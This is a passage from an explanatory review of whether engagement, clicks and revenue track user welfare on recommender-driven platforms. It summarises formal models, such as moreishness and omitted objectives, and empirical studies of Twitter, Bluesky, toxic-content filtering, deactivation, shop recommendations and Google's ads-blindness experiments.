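2. Each item it wants is worth *v* on average. Spending the same time elsewhere would be worth *W*.
3. After each item, it wants another with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
4. Each item also hooks the impulsive self with probability *p*, and the user then continues automatically. The user leaves once the reflective self has had enough and the latest item fails to hook the impulsive self.

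Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content, as with a bowl of crisps. On average, the part of the session that the user wants lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items, and the part that she doesn't want lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items. Each wanted item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*, and each unwanted one costs *W*. So

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

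If expected utility is negative, the user doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. Suppose *q* is 0.8, *v* is 3 and *W* is 1, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

Sessions nearly triple in length while utility falls by 90%. In an experiment that measured session length, every increase in moreishness up to 0.9 would look like an improvement. A small further increase then makes the user quit "cold turkey", with no earlier decline in her sessions to warn the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero utility, the same as she would have had without the app.

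Real users wouldn't all quit at once, because some have better alternatives than others. With the same numbers, people use the app at a moreishness of 0.8 if their alternative is worth up to about 1.67 per item. At 0.9, that limit falls to about 1.07. The people with the best alternatives leave first, and those who stay have longer sessions, so average session length among active users can rise as the service gets worse.

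The impulsive self also supplies much of the data. At a moreishness of 0.9, nine of the 14 items in an average session come after the user has had enough. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural data over-represent quick, emotional reactions, so models trained on them learn more about what people react to than about what they would choose on reflection.

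#### When more engagement does mean more welfare

If nothing hooks the impulsive self, sessions lengthen only because users want more, so improving the content raises both engagement and welfare. Moreishness isn't always bad either, because content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable. If each item in the table is worth 3 + *p* instead of 3, utility climbs from 10 to about 11.5 at a moreishness of 0.55, where sessions last just over six items. Utility then falls, reaching zero when sessions are at their maximum of nearly 20 items.

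Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for users, it must either tempt them more strongly to keep going than the best content does, or keep them interested for longer while giving them less per item, or both. The second can happen without any temptation. For example, someone who wants to know how to connect headphones to a phone is better off with one clear video than with six poor ones, but the six produce a longer session.

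Engagement is therefore a good proxy when no available content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. Suppose *p* never exceeds 0.1, every item's value is within 0.1 of 3, and sessions on the best possible feed last five items. Then maximising engagement lowers the user's utility by at most about 1.3 units, out of roughly 10. But the platform can't tell from session lengths whether these conditions hold.

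The result depends on counting only the reflective self's judgment as welfare. If the pleasure of the later clips counts too, some of the apparent loss disappears. The abrupt quitting depends on users correctly foreseeing how sessions will go. If the woman who opened a video app for one clip and watched thirty usually does this, then in the model she would open the app only if the first clip was worth at least thirty times what she could otherwise do in the time it takes to watch one. More plausibly, she underestimates how long she will stay. People like her keep coming back even when they would be better off without the app, so the platform never sees them quit.

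### Popular items and rare tastes

Users can lose out even if every choice they make is the best one available. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a user who visits a platform repeatedly and sees two recommended items each time. She picks one or does something else, whichever appeals most at the moment. Popular items have an average value of 1 to everyone, and doing something else has an average value of zero. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small fraction of people and −1 to everyone else, and the platform doesn't know in advance who belongs to which group.

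Suppose 1% of users are fans of a niche item. In the model, the item is then worth 99 to each fan, which makes its average value across all users zero. If the platform shows two popular items, users choose one of them 84.5% of the time. If it replaces one with the niche item, non-fans choose a recommendation only 75.5% of the time, while fans almost always do. Because there are few fans, overall engagement falls to about 75.8%.

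An engagement score counts a fan's choice of a niche item she loves the same as a mildly interested person's choice of a popular item. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items, not even to find out who likes them. This holds for any fixed weight the platform places on future visits.

Their alternative policy, PEAR, starts by showing each user one popular item and one niche item. After every visit, it updates the probability that the user is a fan. If the probability falls below its starting value, the policy permanently switches to showing two popular items. When fans are very rare, passing over the niche item on one visit is enough to trigger the switch, so a typical non-fan sees it only about 1.1 times.

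PEAR raises average utility without measuring it. If the platform gives each visit 99% of the weight of the one before, PEAR produces 53.4% more utility and 0.12% less engagement than showing only popular items. If the platform counts only the current visit, PEAR produces 29.3% more utility and 10.6% less engagement. A short experiment would therefore show much of the engagement lost by exploring and little of the benefit.

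The size of these gains depends on how intense niche tastes are. In the model, each fan's benefit grows without limit as fans become rarer. If 1% of users are fans but a niche item is worth only 3 to them, compared with 1 for a popular item, average utility rises by about 1% even if the platform can identify every fan immediately. The calculation adds up utility across people, so one fan's enormous gain outweighs small losses for many others. Besbes and colleagues simulated other distributions of taste, using a simpler policy that shows a mix for a fixed period and then whichever type the user chose more often. Engagement and utility diverged only when strong niche tastes were rare. In those cases, the simpler policy still gave users substantially more utility, with almost no loss of engagement if the platform was patient.

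### Objectives that leave things out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a system's objective omits some of the things people care about and the system can trade them away. In their example, a recommender affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four values. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only the first two values because they are the easiest for the designers to measure.

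Suppose the feed starts with low revenue, high well-being and moderate levels of the rest. (The starting numbers and the path are invented.)

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Maximum proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, giving up some diversity and well-being to raise the proxy is worthwhile, because the feed had too little revenue relative to everything else. Beyond the middle row, the loss of diversity and well-being outweighs each further gain in the proxy, and users and the platform together end up worse off than at the start.

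Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles into a stable state, everything its objective omits ends up at the lowest possible level. True utility can fall below any given level if pushing any one thing to an extreme eventually becomes impossible or requires giving up more than it gains, and if at least one omitted thing can fall far enough.

The second condition determines how severe the harm is. Suppose well-being is 10 minus a tenth of the square of revenue, and the system maximises only revenue. At a revenue of 5, well-being is 7.5 and the total of the two is 12.5. At a revenue of 10, well-being is zero and the total is 10, the same as with no revenue. If well-being can't fall below zero, the damage stops there. If it can fall to −30, revenue rises to 20 and the total drops to −10. Users who can leave a service have some protection of this kind because quitting limits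 their losses, but people who are affected by the service without using it can't protect themselves that way.

The result also depends on a trade-off between what the objective includes and what it omits. If the system can't affect the omitted things, improving the proxy improves true utility by the same amount. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that designers can make steady gains if the system moves in small steps and they keep revising the objective to include whatever matters most at the moment. For this to work, the system must sacrifice omitted things only when doing so raises the proxy, and designers must know when an omitted thing has become more important than an included one. Facebook's cuts to the weight of the angry face were revisions of this sort, and they needed evidence from outside the objective.

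### Honest and dishonest headlines

Publishers can also change what they produce to win clicks. Cunningham describes a simple case in which honest publishers choose their most clickable headlines from those that are true, while dishonest publishers choose from all possible headlines, true or false. The most clickable headlines overall are therefore disproportionately false, even if readers don't prefer false headlines.

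Readers' learned suspicion doesn't solve the problem. In Cunningham's formal version, a headline promises a payoff of *s*, and clicking delivers *s* if the publisher is honest and nothing otherwise. Dishonest publishers use whichever headlines attract the most clicks, until readers' suspicion makes these headlines equally attractive. Every headline promising more than some level *κ* then has the same expected payoff, *κ*, so among those promising *s*, the share that are true is *κ*/*s*.

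If *κ* is 2, all headlines promising less than 2 are true, as are half of those promising 4 and a quarter of those promising 8. A click on a headline promising 4 or 8 is worth 2 on average.

In this example, readers do better choosing the more clickable headlines, which have an expected payoff of 2, than the dull ones, which have a certain payoff of 1. Ranking by clicks leaves them better off than a random order would, but it also shows them more false stories. A feed that removed false stories would serve them better still, because a story with an advertised payoff of 8 would yield 8.

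This explains how engagement and accuracy can each correlate positively with retention but negatively with each other. Correlation is not transitive, which also explains the surrogate paradox. Cunningham gives a formula for combining two such signals when all the variables are jointly normal. Suppose engagement and quality each have a correlation of 0.2 with an item's effect on retention, and −0.3 with each other. The most engaging of 1,000 items then has an expected effect on retention of 0.65 standard deviations and an expected quality of −0.97 standard deviations. Ranking by the sum of engagement and quality raises these to about 1.10 and 1.92.

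The headline model depends on readers being unable to judge an item before they click. Jokes and photographs mostly reveal their quality immediately, so clicks are a better guide to them. The model also assumes that readers eventually find out which stories were false, and that a false story does them no harm beyond the wasted click. In Cunningham's experience, people often rate misinformation as informative and worth their time. If they never discover the mistake, they don't become suspicious enough, and dishonest publishers do even better. If they act on false medical advice, they can end up worse off than if they had read nothing.

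### Can users steer the feed themselves?

If a feed learns from what users do, they may be able to teach it what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models what this would take. A user's reflective self decides whether to accept each recommendation, and her impulsive self decides how long to continue after accepting. The algorithm maximises engagement and infers what kind of user she is from what she accepts and refuses.

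Shirali gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose calm music is worth 5 to her per round and the singer is worth 4, but she listens to the singer for twice as long. If she always accepts both, the singer brings more engagement, so an algorithm that maximises engagement won't play calm music. To make it switch, she must refuse the singer more than half the time, because only then does calm music bring more engagement.

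When most other users are happy with the singer, even this may not be enough, and she has to refuse completely. She then gets nothing in the first round and 5 in every round after it, instead of 4 every time. After five rounds the two strategies have paid the same, so steering is worth it only if she looks more than five rounds ahead. In general, she has to look further ahead than

*r*(good) / (*r*(good) − *r*(tempting))

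where each *r* is what one round of that content is worth to her. If the singer is worth 4.9 instead of 4, she needs to look 50 rounds ahead. A user who isn't that patient gives in and takes the tempting content, even though she could have trained the algorithm. The hardest cases are also the ones with least at stake per round, though small losses can add up over years of use.

A button that signals lack of interest lets a user steer her recommendations while giving up less enjoyment, even if clicking it is a slight nuisance. Suppose each click lowers her payoff by 0.5. She can now use the button to show what she wants and still play the singer just under half the time in the first round. That round is worth about 1.5 to her instead of nothing, and she breaks even after 3.5 rounds instead of five. Clicking would only make her worse off if the algorithm didn't treat it as evidence about what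 she wants.

Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them, that the algorithm knows their strategies, and that the reflective self fully controls whether to accept a recommendation. If the impulsive self makes that decision too, as it often does in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the user can't reliably refuse and so can't send the signal. She may also have to send it again later, because the same person can want calm music in the afternoon and her favourite singer in the evening.

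*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others saw. The paper models a system that learns too little about a minority's tastes and so recommends popular items to everyone, much as the engagement-maximising platform does in the model of Besbes and colleagues. If enough majority users deliberately engage with a niche item, the system starts recommending such items to the people who want them. This works only if the two groups' tastes differ enough, and if the extra engagement is strong enough for the system to detect but not so strong that it misclassifies those majority users as members of the minority.

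Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation using data from the book site Goodreads. Recommendations for niche readers improved significantly, with little loss of overall accuracy. But the simulation assumed that 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books took part, which few real campaigns could count on. The volunteers also have to spend time on books they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. If the platform maximises engagement, their extra activity raises the proxy, so the platform benefits even though the volunteers are protesting against its rankings.

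## Do users value what engagement-ranked social and news feeds show them?

The models in the last section show how engagement could diverge from what users want, but not how often it does. To find out, researchers have to ask people about the posts they see, or change the feed and measure how people feel afterwards. They also have to compare the ranked feed with another feed, usually a chronological one, which is a weak baseline.

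### An audit of Twitter

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested Twitter's ranking in February 2023 on 806 American adults who used the service at least a few times a week. Participants could take part in up to four rounds, and Pandey and Milli, two of the researchers, counted 1,730 sessions in total.

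In each session, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the participant and covered the page so she couldn't see them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts she followed. She then went through all the tweets in random order. For each one, she described the author's emotions and her own, and said whether she wanted Twitter to show her tweets like it. If she considered the tweet political, she also rated its leaning, its hostility towards the other side, and how it made her feel about each side. Every participant judged both sets of tweets, so differences between people can't explain the results.

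The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Participants' answers | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| The author is angry | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| The tweet makes me angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| I want to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's algorithm also chose tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24. Reading them made people feel worse about their opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). Readers felt happier, by 0.12, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall, because a platform that tests its rankings for retention should end up favouring posts that put people in a good mood.

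Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose. If their answers followed a bell curve, they would prefer a random tweet from the ranked timeline to a random chronological one about 52% of the time, a small advantage for a system designed to predict what each person will respond to. Among political tweets, they would prefer the ranked one only about 45% of the time. The overall figure includes political tweets, so the figure for other tweets is presumably somewhat higher than 52%.

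Twitter gave heavy weight to replies, which would favour tweets that readers want to argue with. This may explain the poor result for political tweets, but the audit didn't test which of the predicted actions was responsible.

The audit's participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more often Democrats (56% compared with 43%). They also rated tweets one at a time in a questionnaire, which encourages more reflection than scrolling does. The algorithm also influenced the chronological timeline, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them, so the audit may understate the algorithm's full effect. X has since changed its ranking, so these effect sizes may not apply to its current feed.

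### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third timeline. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. Participants were bound to prefer this timeline, since their own answers had selected it. The more informative result is that its tweets were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those chosen by Twitter's ranking.

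However, the new timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. It also made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side.

A small change to the method largely fixed this. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they broke ties in favor of the less hostile tweet, the timeline contained much less hostility and didn't show people more from their own side. These results all come from a pool of about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by Twitter for engagement. Readers might welcome civil tweets from their opponents if the pool contained more of them.

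Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who got news from social media. The participants had said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts, judging by the company NewsGuard's reliability ratings of news sources. The participants blamed the mismatch on algorithms that put engagement ahead of quality.

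In the interviews, each participant designed a news feed for a fictional person. Kim and colleagues chose this set-up so that participants would be less tempted to give answers that sound good. Participants considered their feeds more satisfying and higher in quality than a feed that maximised engagement. They favoured trustworthy and varied sources but also included entertaining posts and content the fictional person would find relevant.

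Kim and colleagues wanted to learn how people explain the gap between what they say and what they do, so they excluded four people who showed no gap. Their 20 interviews therefore can't show that the gap exists in general, or how common it is. Of the 38 people who reached that screening step, 34 did show a gap, which hints that it may be common, but this was a small group from a paid online panel. The curated feeds are also weak evidence of what people would enjoy, because participants were judging their own work, nobody had to use the feeds afterward, and it is easy to recommend investigative journalism to someone else.

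### Eight weeks on a different feed

In an experiment published in *Nature* in May 2026, William Brady and colleagues tested three feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that they randomly assigned 2,000 active users, all Democrats or Republicans, to one of the feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them in chronological order. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", lowered the ranking of posts from people who post very heavily, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

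Moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common on the engagement feed than on the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more common after it. People on the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts.

After the election, people on the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people on the engagement feed did. The engagement feed made no significant difference to how much people posted, liked or shared, so a platform that compared the feeds only on these actions would have had little reason to choose the one people enjoyed more.

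The enjoyment result may not carry over to other services. Bluesky's users lean left, so many had just seen their candidate lose and may have been unusually tired of political outrage. A research team's engagement ranking is also likely to be a weaker baseline than one a large company has tuned for years.

Engagement ranking doesn't always increase political content. In Meta's 2020 experiments, the share of political posts was 15% higher on Facebook's chronological feed than on its ranked one, and 5% higher on Instagram's, according to Cunningham. The effect seems to depend on the service, its users and the weights it gives to different actions.

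### What happens when toxic posts disappear?

If users dislike toxic posts and see them only because such posts attract clicks, hiding them should reduce engagement and leave users better off. Two experiments have tested parts of this prediction, with surprising results for welfare.

For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extensions of a randomly chosen group also hid posts and comments that software predicted at least three in ten readers would call toxic. This removed about 7% of what the group would have seen, without changing the platforms' own algorithms.

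An index of engagement that combined time, reactions, posts and advertising fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook in the browser fell by 9.2%, or 1.3 minutes a day, and people saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit. The average toxicity of their own posts and comments also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

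Cunningham found an early version of these results odd because it estimated that hiding the most toxic 7% of content on Facebook cut the content people consumed by 20%, or almost three posts for each one hidden. He also suspected that different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups. The 2025 version reports that 10.6% of participants dropped out during the six weeks, with no significant difference between the groups, which answers part of his objection. The effect on the overall index is small enough to be believable, but the fall in Facebook time is still large for the removal of so few posts.

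People spent less time on the platforms, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues warn against assuming that they were worse off, because someone who dislikes toxic posts may still be unable to resist the comments beneath them.

To test this, they showed posts to another 4,120 people, recorded who clicked through to the comments, and then asked how much money each person would want for reading similar posts in future. A higher price suggests a less pleasant experience. People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. There was only suggestive evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. Swearing made no significant difference to the price, and people found a post with swearing more entertaining than a milder version. According to the 2025 abstract, engagement and welfare "are not necessarily aligned". The abstract of a May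 2026 revision keeps the findings on engagement but no longer mentions welfare.

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment that measured welfare more directly. A similar extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, and 664 people completed standard questionnaires about anxiety and depression. After six weeks, hiding toxic posts had worsened symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations and raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points.

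Loneliness also rose, by 0.34 standard deviations. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues favour the explanation that toxic posts are often part of people's social lives. An angry post from a cousin may be unpleasant, but it tells you what your cousin is upset about. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where communities form around topics. Among the toxic political posts that the extension hid and whose side could be identified, most came from the user's own side.

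The experiment controlled well for disruption to the feed by hiding a matching share of non-toxic posts at random for another group, whose mental health didn't change. The result was similar during the 2024 election campaign and outside it, and symptoms were still higher six weeks after the main test ended. But the effect is larger than the benefit other researchers found from quitting Facebook altogether. That is hard to believe of a change participants barely noticed, so the result needs replication.

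If the result holds up, it supports the defenders of engagement ranking more than its critics. In the earlier experiment, hiding toxic posts reduced engagement, which by the usual revealed-preference argument would mean that users were worse off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues had good reasons to reject that inference, yet in the follow-up, users of broadly similar services were worse off on a clinical measure. The result also suggests that asking people which posts they want could miss something, since few would ask for more toxic posts from their relatives. The Bluesky result doesn't directly contradict this, because its feed replaced toxic posts with constructive ones and the researchers measured enjoyment, not symptoms.

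### Paying people to leave

Other experiments have paid people to stop using social media or to use it less. According to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' summary of this work, deactivating Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections improved subjective well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Deactivating it before the 2020 election improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06 standard deviations. In another experiment, people offered $2.50 for every hour they gave up cut their social media use by 56 minutes a day. They must have placed little value on that time, at least when they agreed to give it up.

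These are direct measures of welfare, and they suggest that the average participant was slightly better off without Facebook. But they don't isolate the effect of ranking, because someone who deactivates her account loses her groups, her friends' news and the advertisements along with the ranked feed, and gains time for something else. Suppose her welfare is 10 without Facebook and 9 with its ranked feed. Ranking hurts her if her welfare with a chronological feed would be 9.5, and helps her if it would be 8. Deactivation would raise her welfare by 1 in both cases, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

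There is also evidence that Facebook could do harm without engagement ranking. Its spread across American colleges between 2004 and 2006 worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, and Facebook had no News Feed for most of that time.

### The case for ranked feeds

The simplest argument for ranked feeds is that people spend more time on them, as they did in Meta's 2020 experiments. In a 2018 Facebook experiment that Cunningham describes, removing most of the ranking reduced interactions such as comments and reshares by about 20%, but reduced time spent by only 3% after ten days. The loss of time seemed to be growing, so a longer test might have shown a larger drop. Still, a company that measured only interactions would have estimated a much larger loss to users than one that measured only time spent.

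Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told reporters in Australia on 10 September 2026 that when people switch to a chronological feed, satisfaction scores drop sharply and engagement can fall by as much as 50% (*Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, Constantin, 2026). He attributed this to the feed getting "overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers", which post far more often than friends do.

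Mosseri was responding to a planned Australian law that would require platforms to let users opt out of recommended content or risk heavy fines (Reynoso, 2026, *Australia targets big tech with algorithm opt-out bill*). Constantin points out that the law's supporters want engagement to fall. She also argues that Instagram created the problem of brands flooding feeds, because its ranking rewarded them for posting so much. If she is right, a chronological feed might improve once brands lost that reward, though they might post even more if that were the only way to reach the top.

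The claim about satisfaction is more relevant because it rests on what users say rather than how long they stay. It also agrees with the Twitter audit, where people slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, though that difference of 0.06 standard deviations is much smaller than a sharp drop. Instagram may be different, since engagement should be a better guide to what users value in photos and short videos than in political claims. But Mosseri has a commercial interest in the answer, and a satisfaction score is hard to interpret without the survey question, the size of the drop and random assignment of users to the chronological feed. People who have never had to prune the list of accounts they follow may also dislike a chronological feed at first and come to like it later.

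US teenagers will soon be able to opt out of Instagram's algorithm. In *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*, Hutchinson (2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that Instagram had introduced the option as the first part of a legal settlement over social media harms. The teenagers who choose it will not be a random sample, so their satisfaction won't settle whether users in general value engagement-ranked feeds.

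Platforms' own surveys provide further support for ranking. Companies have often asked users about content they consider sensitive, such as abuse, nudity and hyper-partisan politics. The results are mixed, according to Cunningham, but platforms have often been disappointed to find that users feel fairly positive about such content. This is compatible with the Twitter audit, because participants who wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than those from their chronological timelines could still have liked both.

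Cunningham also gives a reason to be careful with platform surveys that find the opposite. Companies try several wordings and pick the one whose answers best match their internal measures of quality and sensitivity, which leads to awkward questions such as whether a post is "good for the world". The results therefore partly reflect the company's view of what users should want.

### What people say about the feeds themselves

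Opinion polls cover types of feed rather than individual posts. In 2026, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones.

In an earlier YouGov poll that asked about each system separately, 76% of people thought chronological display was a good idea and 48% thought the same of algorithmic display, so at least 24% approved of both. Many people seem to want the option of a chronological feed while keeping the ranked one.

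The heaviest users have the most experience of ranked feeds, which is a reason to take their preference for ranking seriously. But people who like ranking are also more likely to become heavy users, while people who dislike it may have cut back or left. Platforms learn most from heavy users, because someone who spends three hours a day on a service generates far more data than someone who spends ten minutes, whereas a poll counts them equally. Even if engagement perfectly measured what each person wanted, adding it up across users would favour the group that likes ranking most.

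Polls also can't show how much of the appeal of a chronological feed comes from being able to choose it. In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) offered half of their participants a filter for toxic politics on a fictional platform, but showed everyone the same posts. Participants who were offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform. However, those who chose to filter rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who weren't given the choice did.

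## Do clicks, sales and revenue track the interests of shoppers and ad viewers?

A purchase is stronger evidence of what a shopper values than a click or a like, because she has to pay for it. Someone who pays $25 for a kettle expects it to be worth at least $25 to her. Online shops can count their revenue directly, but revenue doesn't measure how much shoppers benefit. A shopper's gain is what the product is worth to her minus its price.

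### What a purchase adds to a click

*Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) reviews published field tests, several of which showed clicks and sales diverging. In a shop for mobile phone games, some algorithms raised interest in games without leading to downloads. Downloads didn't reliably predict sales either, and some algorithms favoured games with free trial versions. At an online DVD retailer, recommendations based on what other customers had bought raised sales by 35% compared with no recommendations. Recommendations based on what others had looked at had a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. Clicks can also understate an improvement. At eBay, a new ranking method raised clicks by about 3% and revenue by 6%.

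Tests that measured sales directly often found increases of 1% to 5%. Reported gains in clicks are often far larger, but some of them are only clicks moved from elsewhere. A new method for Google News raised clicks on its recommendations by about 30% among fairly active readers, but those readers clicked less on the rest of the page, so the site's total clicks did not rise.

A purchase is only evidence of what the buyer expected when she paid. A shop can subtract refunds from its sales, but returning things takes effort. If a $30 jumper turns out to be worth $20 to her, she would gain $10 by returning it, but she will keep it if avoiding a trip to the post office is worth more than $10 to her. The shop's sales figures then count the jumper the same way as a purchase she was happy with. They also miss any regret that sets in after the return deadline.

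When a shop ranks products by profit, it steers people towards those with higher margins, and the harm is harder to detect because the buyer may be content. Suppose one kettle costs $25 and is worth $40 to a shopper, and another costs $40 and is worth $45 to her. If she sees both, she buys the cheaper one and gains $15. If the ranking puts the expensive one at the top and the cheaper one on page three, she probably buys the expensive one and gains $5. The shop makes one sale either way but takes in $15 more, while she is $10 worse off and has no reason to complain or return the kettle.

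### Sales that would have happened anyway

About 35% of Amazon's sales came from recommendations, according to a much-repeated statement that Jannach and Jugovac trace to the company's chief executive in 2006. Some of those sales might have happened without the recommendations. If 1,000 people buy batteries after clicking on a recommendation and 900 of them would have searched for batteries and bought them anyway, the recommendation caused 100 sales. Estimating that number requires comparing people who saw the recommendation with similar people who didn't.

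Click counts can also miss sales that recommendations prompt. When one online grocer introduced a recommender, purchases made directly from its lists added only 0.3% to revenue. But sales in one category rose by up to 26%, because the lists reminded people of products they then found for themselves.

Counting the 900 buyers who already wanted batteries makes the recommender look more effective to the shop than it is. What these shoppers gained is easier to judge than what the other 100 did, because the recommendation saved them a search. The other 100 may have discovered something useful or bought on impulse, and the extra revenue is the same either way.

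### Why final sales are a noisy test

A shop may also be unable to tell whether a change to its rankings raised sales. Turnbull, a search specialist who used to work at the e-commerce software company Shopify, wrote in 2026 that his team judged search by the total value of goods sold. One random purchase of a $50,000 Rolex could ruin a test. If 2% of 100,000 shoppers spend $50 each, total sales are $100,000, so the watch would add 50%.

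Counting buyers instead of dollars solves the watch problem, but purchases are still rare. By the usual rule of thumb for planning experiments, if 40% of shoppers click on a search result, a shop needs about 60,000 shoppers in each group to detect a 2% relative improvement in that rate. If only 2% of shoppers buy, it needs almost 2 million in each group to detect the same relative improvement in purchases.

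Turnbull recommends judging search by nearby signals, such as clicks followed by time spent reading or products added to the basket from the results page, and studying separately how these signals relate to sales and retention. This is sensible engineering, but a purchase is better evidence than a click of what the shopper values. It is also worse evidence of whether the search results were good, since price, stock and delivery affect it too. The nearby signals are only as useful as their measured link to later outcomes, and in the games shop that link was weak.

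### Google's study of ads blindness

Showing more ads raises an advertising platform's revenue immediately, but people who see many poor ads may learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), who all worked on Google's search ads, call this ads blindness in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They call the opposite effect, in which good ads make people more willing to click, ads sightedness.

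An invented example shows why a short A/B test misses the effect. Advertisers pay $0.50 per click, and Google tries showing 20% more ads.

| | Ads per 1,000 searches | Click rate | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual number of ads | 2,000 | 5% | $50 |
| More ads, first day | 2,400 | 5% | $60 |
| More ads, once users have adjusted | 2,400 | 3.75% | $45 |
| Same users, back to the usual number | 2,000 | 3.75% | $37.50 |

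If the click rate takes 45 days to fall halfway to its eventual level, revenue is still 14% above its original level after two weeks. It doesn't drop below that original level until about day 71.

Running the test for longer isn't enough, because seasons and changes to the system alter the immediate effect of the extra ads over several months. These variations can be larger than the learned effect. Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to correct for them with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

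Their first method adds a final period in which both groups see the same ads. Any remaining difference, such as the gap between $50 and $37.50 in the example, must come from what users learned earlier. The drawback is that it takes months of treatment to get a result.

The second method gives a daily reading. Google recruits a fresh random group each day to see the extra ads, from a pool of people who almost always see the usual number. It compares them with people who have seen the extra ads for months. Both groups see the same ads that day, but only one has had time to adjust, so the example would show $60 against $45. (Google actually tracked cookies, the small files that identify a browser, which is an imperfect way of following a person.)

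*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports on ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. After each change, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, at roughly the same rate each time. The main cause was the quality of the ads they had previously seen or clicked, measured by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they led to. Google could then estimate long-term effects from quality measures available within a short test.

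Google used these results to change its auction's ranking formula in 2011. The new formula accounted for the long-term effect of showing each ad, with more emphasis on whether users were satisfied after clicking. Google also used the results to cut the number of ads in its smartphone search by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues report was good for both users and the business.

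This is strong evidence that short-term revenue can mislead a company about its own interests. But it comes from Google more than a decade ago and reveals little about how many ads the company shows now. The measure also detects only harm that makes people click less. People learn to ignore ads after seeing irrelevant ones, but someone persuaded by an ad to take out an expensive loan may not click less afterwards. Because the experiments randomised users, they also couldn't measure how advertisers would respond, as Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge.

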